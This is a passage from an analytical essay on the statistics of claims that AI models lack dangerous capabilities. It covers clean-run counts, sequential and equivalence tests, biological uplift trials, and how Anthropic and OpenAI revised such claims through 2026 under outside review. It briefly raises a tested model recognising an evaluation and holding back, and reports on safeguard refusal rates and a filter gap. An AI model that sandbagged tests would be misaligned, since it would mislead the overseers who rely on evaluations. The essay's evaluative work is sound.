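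3. Those odds equal the prior odds of danger, O₀, multiplied by the likelihood ratio Λ, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable.
4. So the test result justifies a release only if Λ ≤ τ, where τ = 1/(L × O₀).

This puts a number on inductive risk, since a worse mistake means a larger L and so a lower threshold for Λ.

Suppose a dangerous model succeeds 1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.5%. For n clean runs,

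Λ = (0.99 / 0.995)ⁿ.

With 300 clean runs, Λ is about 0.22. If the prior odds are even, this justifies a release only if L is below about 4.5, meaning that releasing a dangerous model would be less than 4.5 times as bad as a needless delay. That might be true for a monitored pilot, but it is hard to believe for published weights.

The same 300 runs met the 1% limit at 95% confidence, but from even odds they leave an 18% probability that the model is dangerous. This is because 300 straight failures would be fairly surprising from either model, happening 4.9% of the time with a dangerous model and 22% of the time with an acceptable one. The answer depends heavily on which two hypotheses the developer compares. If the acceptable model had a success rate of zero, Λ would be 0.049 and the same runs would justify a release for any L up to about 20.

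It also depends on the prior odds, as these examples for the 1% and 0.5% hypotheses illustrate.

| Loss ratio L | Prior odds of danger | Threshold τ | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Even | 0.33 | 219 |
| 100 | Even | 0.01 | 915 |
| 1,000 | Even | 0.001 | 1,372 |
| 1,000 | 1 to 100 | 0.1 | 458 |
| 100 | 1 to 100 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is reasonable for a program that sorts leaves, but for a frontier model it shows how an optimistic developer can cancel out high stakes by assuming low prior odds. The developer should therefore have to justify O₀ with evidence, such as how close the previous model came to the threshold.

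Each tenfold rise in L adds only about 457 clean runs, so the calculation requires just 2,743 runs even if a dangerous release is a million times worse than a delay. That is too few, because if a success could be that harmful, a rate of 0.5% would not be acceptable either. Higher stakes usually mean that the developer has to lower both rates, which takes far more runs than raising L.

Kaur's table of required sample sizes shows the difference. Each column gives a dangerous model's success rate, and an acceptable model has half that rate.

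| What a clean result has to achieve | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep the chance of clearing a dangerous model below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divide the odds of danger by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds of danger by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If nobody can afford more than 100,000 trials, everything in the first three columns is feasible and nothing in the last one is. In general, the lowest rate that a feasible benchmark can deal with is about

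−ln τ / (N × (1 − r)),

where N is the largest affordable number of trials and r is the acceptable rate divided by the dangerous one. With N = 100,000 and r = 0.5, this is 0.0014% for halving the odds of danger and 0.0092% for dividing them by 100. So higher stakes also increase the range of rates that testing can't settle.

Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below this line, because nobody has good estimates of the rates. If a danger might fall below it, Kaur advises developers to stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. A scoring rule that also counts partial successes can help, because the event it counts is more common and therefore easier to rule out.

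Carmakers face the same limit. The standard ISO 21448 lets them turn an acceptable level of risk into a required amount of test driving. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) give an example in which automatic emergency braking must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Traffic statistics give the average distance between collisions. If unwanted braking events are independent and occur at a constant rate (a Poisson model), a test with no such events must cover about three times that distance to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement. For more highly automated cars, the same method requires an infeasible amount of driving. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the driving and found none that could fully replace it, so developers of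 AI models shouldn't assume that other evidence will be easy to find.

### Repeated prompts and tests that cannot see the capability

All these figures assume independent attempts. If the team wrote 12 prompts and ran each 25 times, the runs for a given prompt tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 300 runs carry about as much information as 88 independent ones.

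Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends calculating the bound with a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own success rate. With the same correlation, that model gives an upper bound of about 2.0% at 95% confidence, twice the original figure. New prompts lower the bound more than repeats of old ones, and the team would need 25 clean prompts, or 625 runs, to get it below 1%.

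Reports can leave it unclear which unit the testers counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 stated that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Kaur points out that readers can calculate the rate per prompt from these figures but not the rate per response, which matters more for users.

The opposite mistake is to count one long attack as many trials. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one campaign. But a single campaign can provide strong evidence if it discriminates well between dangerous and acceptable models. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Kaur calculates that a passive benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to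 provide as much evidence when a dangerous model's success rate is 0.1%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than one failure in the first case.

Positive controls supply the first of these rates. In the earlier example, a model known to have the capability succeeded in 60 of 300 attempts, or 20%. If the tested model were as easy to elicit, 14 straight failures would be enough to rule out the capability at 95% confidence, and the other 286 would add little. That assumption is the weak point, because it would be wrong if the tested model recognised the test and held back.

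Extra runs can't repair a faulty set-up. Let h be the probability that the test would miss a dangerous capability however many times the team ran it, perhaps because the model lacked a tool. A dangerous model then has at least probability h of producing a clean result, so Λ can't fall below h. Starting from even odds, if h is 5%, no number of runs can justify a release when L is above 20. To justify one when L is 1,000, the team must get h below 0.1%. These limits express in numbers the difference between high confidence and a safe belief.

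### Power and stopping early

A test can also fail to clear a model whose success rate is below the limit. Power is the chance that a test supports a claim when the claim is true. For an absence claim, it is the chance of clearing such a model. The table compares three tests of a 1% limit, all with α of at most 5%.

| Runs | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing a model at 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% |
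|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 3% | 44% | More than 99% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 4% | 79% | More than 99% |

A rule that allows no successes requires few runs, but most models with a success rate of half the limit will fail it. A developer facing such a rule will be tempted to try again after a failure. If it discards each failed batch of 299 runs and starts a new one, a model exactly at the 1% limit has about a 22% chance of passing at least one of five batches. The developer would then report only the 299 runs without a success and still claim 95% confidence.

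Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact power curves for such tests. They report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

They propose Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which lets testers check the result after every run without inflating the error rates. The test compares two success rates fixed in advance, such as 1% for a dangerous model and 0.5% for an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.99/0.995, and each success doubles it. If the testers accept a 5% chance of clearing the dangerous model and a 20% chance of rejecting the acceptable one, they clear the model being tested when the ratio falls to 0.0625 and reject it when the ratio reaches 4.75. If the model never succeeds, they can clear it after 551 runs. Each success adds about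 138 runs to that.

By Wald's approximation, testing a model with a true rate of 0.5% would take about 1,200 runs on average, compared with about 2,000 in the fixed test with similar error rates. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent. The saving doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as testers follow the stopping rule and keep every run.

More flexible methods let testers stop whenever they like. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values, scores whose average can't exceed 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. In that case, a running score of this kind has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so testers can reject the hypothesis when it does. For the 1% limit, they could use the inverse of the likelihood ratio above, which rises slightly each time the model fails and halves each time it succeeds. It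 reaches 20 after 595 clean runs, compared with 299 in the fixed test. Being free to stop at any time generally means losing some power, according to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026). Testers still can't use weak prompts, because the calculation assumes that a dangerous model would have at least a 1% chance of success on every run.

### Testing several capabilities

Suppose a developer tests for biological, cyber and autonomy capabilities, each with α = 0.05, and the model has all three. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of them wrongly clears the model is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt two standard corrections for such cases. The simpler one, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of tests. With three tests and a 1% limit, each test would need 408 clean runs instead of 299.

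The developer needs this correction if it publishes a list of absent capabilities and wants at most a 5% chance that anything on the list is wrong. It doesn't need the correction if it claims only that the model has none of the three capabilities, because it would make that claim only if all three tests came out clean. If the model had the cyber capability, for example, the cyber test would come out clean at most 5% of the time, so the developer would wrongly make the combined claim at most 5% of the time. The combined claim is therefore statistically no harder to support than the strictest of the three individual claims, unlike on DeRose's account with one sphere for each proposition.

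Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. This seems to conflict with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, but the warning is about uplift studies, where the starting assumption is that the model makes no difference. In those studies, a correction makes it harder to raise an alarm. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports one set of simulations with 20 outcomes in which the correction cut the chance of any false positive from 64% to about 5%, but only about 1.3 of 3 real effects were detected. When the starting assumption is that the model is dangerous, the same correction makes it harder to declare the model safe. A reviewer should check which mistake α limits before correcting anything.

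### Trials with people

The standard test in uplift studies measures how surprising the data would be if the model made no difference. If the data aren't surprising enough, researchers report "no significant difference". That may mean that the model doesn't help, or that the study was too small or the results too variable to detect the help it gives. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes confusing these two possibilities as one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

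In each of the three invented trials below, 5% of people succeed in both groups, so someone could report "no significant difference" for all of them. The upper limits on the uplift ratio come from a standard approximation that is rough for the smallest trial.

| People in each group | Successes in each group | Upper limit on the uplift ratio | Rules out fivefold uplift? | Rules out twofold uplift? |
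|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 9.7 | No | No |
| 200 | 10 | 2.05 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1.4 | Yes | Yes |

Equivalence testing fixes this problem by reversing the null hypothesis, which becomes that there is an effect at least as large as a margin set in advance (Lakens 2017, *Equivalence Tests*). The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one against a large positive effect and one against a large negative effect. If both tests reject their null hypotheses, the researchers conclude that any effect is smaller than the margin. With α = 0.05, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margins. A developer worried only that the model helps attackers can drop the lower margin and test only against the upper one.

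The margin, like p₀, is part of the claim, while α is again part of the standard of evidence. If a developer claims "no meaningful uplift" without giving a margin, nobody can check the claim. For example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a 95% interval for the ratio from 0.24 to 2.62, which excludes a fivefold uplift but not a twofold one.

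A study can find a statistically significant uplift and also show that it is smaller than the margin. "Some uplift, but less than twofold" is then a valid result. A study can also fail to establish either, and a developer should report that result as inconclusive.

Tomek and colleagues say that no universal rule determines the margin, which depends on the context and the consequences of acting on the result. They recommend that researchers state the margin prominently and justify it. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin can use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That would be a poor rule for dangerous capabilities, because a developer with a small study could treat a large uplift as negligible. The margin should be based on the harm that the extra successes could do.

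Narrow margins require large samples. Lakens calculates that with α = 0.05 and a true effect of zero, two one-sided tests need 70 people in each group for an 80% chance of excluding a difference of half a standard deviation. Excluding a fifth of a standard deviation takes 429 people per group, and a tenth takes 1,713. Halving the margin therefore takes about four times as many people, whereas halving p₀ takes twice as many runs if testers see no successes. Vaccaro and colleagues list published uplift studies with 8, 10 and 25 participants in each group. An 80% chance of excluding even a difference of 0.8 standard deviations takes 28 per group, more than any of these studies had.

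Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to design studies around the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold gain as an example. They recommend at least 95% power to detect it at α = 0.05, because missing a dangerous uplift is worse than raising a false alarm. Psychologists often use 80% power, but a study with that power would miss an uplift of exactly that size one time in five.

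If nobody in either group succeeds, the uplift ratio is undefined, but the formula for clean runs still works if we count people instead of attempts. Suppose 50 novices use the model and all fail. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the success rate for such novices is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. If 1,000 similar people tried after a release, the data would be compatible with as many as 58 of them succeeding.

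## How developers have made and revised absence claims

In early 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Neither study found a statistically significant difference between people who had a model and people who had only the internet. By late 2026, leading developers no longer claimed that their best models cannot give novices dangerous help with known biological weapons. Their remaining absence claims concerned higher thresholds.

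### The RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024

For RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked 12 teams of three people to each plan an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could spend up to 80 hours. Experts then scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale.

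RAND concluded that planning such an attack lay "beyond the capability frontier" of the models as assistive tools. Four plans per condition are weak support for this claim of absent capability. Even if all eight plans made with a model's help were unworkable, the data wouldn't rule out, at 95% confidence, a success rate of almost a third for such teams. Comparing four plans with four others can also miss a large gain from using a model. RAND acknowledged that it hadn't measured how far the models were from being able to help, so nobody could tell from the study whether the next generation would be able to.

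OpenAI's study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, included 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The experts given GPT-4 had a version that answered dangerous questions the public version would refuse. Participants worked on tasks from five stages of making and releasing a biological weapon, and graders marked their answers out of 10.

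With GPT-4, the experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and the students 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". "At most" implies an upper limit on the uplift, which a lack of statistical significance doesn't establish. To establish a limit, OpenAI would have needed to test for equivalence against a margin chosen in advance. It had no such margin, and called for more research into which scores would indicate a meaningful increase in risk.

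The result also depended on a correction for testing several outcomes, which is used because anyone who tests enough outcomes will eventually find a difference by luck. OpenAI noted that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only outcome tested. Without the correction, OpenAI would have had to report that gain as significant, though its importance was unknown. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that the correction guards against false alarms, when missing a real danger would be much worse. The possibility of a lucky result is a good reason not to announce that GPT-4 helps, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 has no effect.

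### Uplift trials in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic reported a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had its model Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, which Anthropic calculated as an uplift of 2.53 times. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 gave an uplift of 1.70 times. Anthropic estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would add little risk, and that one of 5 times or more would add a lot. The measured uplift for Claude Opus 4 was just under 2.8 times, but each group had only 8 to 10 people, so the true uplift could easily have been higher than 2.8.

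Vaccaro and colleagues criticise the studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing control conditions and methods too different to compare. They want every trial to include a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. If people using the model do worse than the model alone, they aren't getting the most out of it, and more skilful users might do better.

The much larger 2026 trial by Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to carry out tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with language models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that models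 increased success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues found a much bigger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested novices on problems they could solve at a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which a third, model-only condition is meant to reveal.

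These two results are compatible because they concern different tasks. A novice may get the right answer from a model and still contaminate the cells. A developer could cite Hong and colleagues for "no significant uplift" in laboratory work, but not in planning or troubleshooting at a computer. Zhang and colleagues' interval lies above twofold and includes the fivefold gain that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a safety concern.

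Trial results also go out of date quickly, since a large trial can take months to plan and run while developers keep releasing models. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to fit a statistical model that predicts uplift from a new model's benchmark scores, and repeating the human trial only as a spot check or when the forecast is worrying. This would be cheaper, but the forecast is reliable only if benchmark scores and uplift stay related as models improve.

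### From "does not have" to "cannot rule out"

Until May 2025, Anthropic had judged all its models to be below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. When the company released Claude Opus 4, it said it hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, but that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a level of risk and for the stronger safeguards that go with it. The company put those safeguards in place without claiming that the model had the capability.

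Under a policy it had adopted in October 2024, Anthropic had to treat a model as over the threshold if it couldn't show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Earlier models had been weak enough to pass this test. Claude Opus 4 faced the same test but did better on the company's biological evaluations, so Anthropic could no longer support the absence claim.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a web browser and other tools for its user. It treated the system as having reached the High threshold for biology and chemistry, which covers systems that could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the system could give such help, and called the decision precautionary.

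It is harder to say what changed in the case of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's framework measured uplift against the tools available in 2021, so rivals' later releases couldn't make the system's uplift look smaller, and the meaning of the claim stayed the same. But OpenAI presented its precautionary treatment of the system as a choice, and it may have begun to require stronger evidence for an absence claim as its systems improved. If it had required definitive proof that the system *could* help a novice, the same results would have left ChatGPT agent below the threshold.

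In both cases, the company stopped claiming to know that the model lacked the capability, and it changed its safeguards without claiming that the model had it. That is a sensible way to handle results near a threshold, but it gives the public little information about which result would have been low enough to support the old claim.

### Absence claims for the newest models

Anthropic has since gone further than "cannot rule out". In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities and safety. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) lists OpenAI's ratings for its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The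 table combines these ratings with Anthropic's findings about Mythos 5.1 and its November successor, Mythos 5.2.

| Model | Threshold | Developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Meaningful help in making a known chemical or biological weapon | Met |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Replacing the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon | Not met, "with some uncertainty" |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost | Not met, and not close |
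| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Doubling the pace of AI progress | Not met, but uncertain |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | High for biology and chemistry | Met |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Critical for biology and chemistry | Not met |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Critical for cybersecurity | Met |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | High for AI self-improvement | Met |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | High for AI self-improvement | Not met |

Anthropic sells its models in two forms, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A claim that one lacks a capability therefore applies to the other too, if it is about what the model can do and not what the safeguards block.

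In cybersecurity, a demonstration can immediately disprove an absence claim. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its Critical rating after expert-led testing. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system's kernel and built working attacks on them.

The claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is below the Critical threshold for biology must rest on tasks the model failed or did only moderately well. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of evaluations for the High and Critical biological thresholds, followed by further assessments included for information. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), Turner quotes OpenAI's account of two new exercises.

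In one evaluation, Sequitur Research had the model modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and then design a way to check its work. The task would have taken weeks in a real laboratory. OpenAI said that "we do not yet have an indicative threshold" for concerning uplift. Without one, no score could support a claim that the uplift was below a concerning level.

In the other exercise, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They reported that the model "shows weakness" at this and struggles to combine known concepts in novel ways. Since this version had no safeguards, refusals probably don't explain the result. But the experts were told to use minimal, open-ended prompts, to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge who is just starting to look for ideas. Their verdict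 is evidence of what that kind of user could do, but much weaker evidence of what a trained virologist could do with careful prompting. OpenAI withheld the details because they might draw attention to dangerous ideas, which is reasonable but leaves outsiders with only the verdict.

SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tested the same model before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6% and about three points above GPT-6 Astra. The model did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on a test about human pathogens, but worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. A version without safeguards scored 69.8% on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, compared with 72.8% for its predecessor. SecureBio describes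 these as mixed changes, not a distinct step change.

This is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra isn't much more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra. It doesn't show that either model is far below the Critical threshold, because it only compares the two models with each other. The knowledge scores do at least exclude questions that the model refused.

When a developer no longer claims that a model lacks a capability, its safety case has to rely on safeguards, and evidence about those can also be unreliable. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests in the DNA-order test, although earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, and versions with the full production safeguards always refused. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026),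 a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its filters.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

The best-documented recent dispute is about whether AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress. Developers worry about this because a company whose models help build their successors might produce dangerous systems faster than anyone can make them safe.

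*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company meets it if one of its models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if it comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of improvement across its models, meaning two years of baseline progress in one year. Anthropic must compare this pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

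The wording of this threshold was new in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Someone who compares "not met" in a card from before the update with "not met" in a later one is therefore comparing different claims. After the update, the definition stayed the same while Anthropic's statements about it changed:

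- In August, Anthropic said publicly that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".
- On 26 October, in its filing to sell shares to the public, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 9 November, its card for Mythos 5.2 stated that the company didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
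- On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and not on what it had observed from current models.

As Zinner points out, the last two statements can both be true. In the card, Anthropic judged only Mythos 5.2, while in the amended filing it judged its overall progress, including models it had yet to build. Reconciling the two statements therefore doesn't require two standards for "know".

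The August statement is more troubling because Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was below the threshold of 2, while its private report, based on the same evidence, in effect said that the company could not rule out being above it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated that its figures implied an acceleration of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's private comment that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", though the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

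METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July, the last date covered, had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they hadn't. Although METR doubted Anthropic's claim about the threshold, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

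The estimates of the acceleration vary widely, and they don't all use the same measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, collects two from Anthropic's system cards. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports how METR's main estimate changes under other assumptions.

| Source of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Private August report, as calculated by METR | 1.97 |
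| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku system card | About 1.7 |
| METR's main benchmark analysis, November | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |

To claim that the acceleration is below 2, Anthropic needs an upper limit below 2. METR's main interval extends to 2.8, so these figures don't establish whether the acceleration is above or below 2. The interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include.

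METR's other reasons for its judgement appear in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff examined internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI.

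Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR's measurement alone does not establish this, because one baseline in the policy is the fastest extended progress without much help from AI, while METR compared the recent pace with a fixed 19-month period. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of the time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. If an earlier period was faster, a doubling by METR's measure might be less than a doubling by Anthropic's.

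Cotra also explains why staff surveys are a poor guide to the threshold. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving methods takes experiments as well as labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that amount, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that sustaining the faster pace now takes a labour speed-up of about ten times. Anthropic's staff reported about twelve times in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. On this model, a company whose researchers feel twice as productive could still be far from the threshold.

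The wording of Anthropic's threshold did not change between August and November, but the evidence did. Mowshowitz attributes the rise in the benchmark estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 to the inclusion of more internal models. However, Anthropic based its November determination on expectations, which the policy had always allowed. There is good reason to allow this, because the research behind faster progress happens before benchmarks show it, and a company that waits for observations will act late.

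Expectations are also much harder to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts that it couldn't publish. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic received new forecasts or began to require less evidence before acting on the ones it had.

Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to look for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and testing systematically for misalignment. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally.

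### Criticism of the evaluation reports

By 2025, critics were complaining that companies' evaluation reports didn't support their claims. Developers listed test scores, concluded that a model lacked a dangerous capability, and seldom explained how the scores supported that conclusion or what score would have changed it. They sometimes withheld useful tools from the model or counted only its first attempt. Outside evaluators who tried harder to elicit a capability sometimes got much better results. Developers also changed or dropped tests without explaining why.

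A review by METR (2026), published in May, found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had few respondents, broad questions and a framing that could affect the answers. Earlier research by METR had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. The threshold in the August report covers that possibility.

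Better tests might have made the survey less important, but developers are running out of tests that can show a model is *far* from replacing researchers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company kept its risk rating for automated research at "low" with less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show further improvement. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A saturated test can't support an absence claim because a model that gets nearly everything right might be barely able to do the tasks or able to do much harder ones.

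In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz instead complains that Anthropic concedes versions of several objections in its August report but doesn't change its conclusions. A company can reasonably acknowledge a doubt and keep its conclusion if it explains why the doubt is too small to matter. Otherwise, it leaves a known defeater unresolved.

Companies have answered some critics by changing the model, as OpenAI did after SecureBio's interim findings, and others by letting evaluators see more. METR has accepted no payment for its work, and Anthropic gave it more access for the October assessment than METR had expected. But Anthropic also kept the right to redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said this evidence was confidential and could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for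 its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

The reason for the redactions is plausible, because a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could speed up the race. But METR observed that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The public can't examine the evidence, so they can't check whether it would meet a stricter standard than METR's.

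## Fixing the standard before testing

When Anthropic changed its statements about the pace of its AI research in 2026, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had new evidence or had begun to require less. They could have told if the company had published beforehand how much evidence it would need. The argument for doing this routinely runs as follows:

1. If nobody states the standard, a reader of "We know it cannot" can't tell which possibilities of error the evidence excludes.
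2. The developer writes the safety case and usually gains from a release.
3. Someone who chooses a standard after seeing the results can choose one that the results meet.
4. Other people will reuse the claim for decisions with more at stake.
5. So the developer should write down the standard, and the decision it is for, before testing.

### What the argument assumes

For a contextualist, an unstated standard is a serious defect, because readers can't tell what "We know it cannot" means without knowing the speaker's situation. Invariantists should want the standard in writing too, because readers can't tell from the sentence whether the testers considered fine-tuning. The rest of the argument is about incentives and readers' habits, so it applies equally to a file that never uses the word "know".

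The developer should state the standard before testing because it has an interest in the result. A standard stated afterwards could still tell readers what the evidence excludes, but the developer could choose it to fit the result. Suppose the model had succeeded twice in its 300 attempts. The upper bound on its success rate at 95% confidence would be about 2.1%, which is too high for a limit of 1 in 100. If nobody had written that limit down, the developer could report, with correct statistics, that the model succeeds in fewer than 1 in 40 attempts and call this an inability.

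A written standard also protects the developer, because without one, a reviewer who dislikes a release could respond to each clean result by asking for a harder test.

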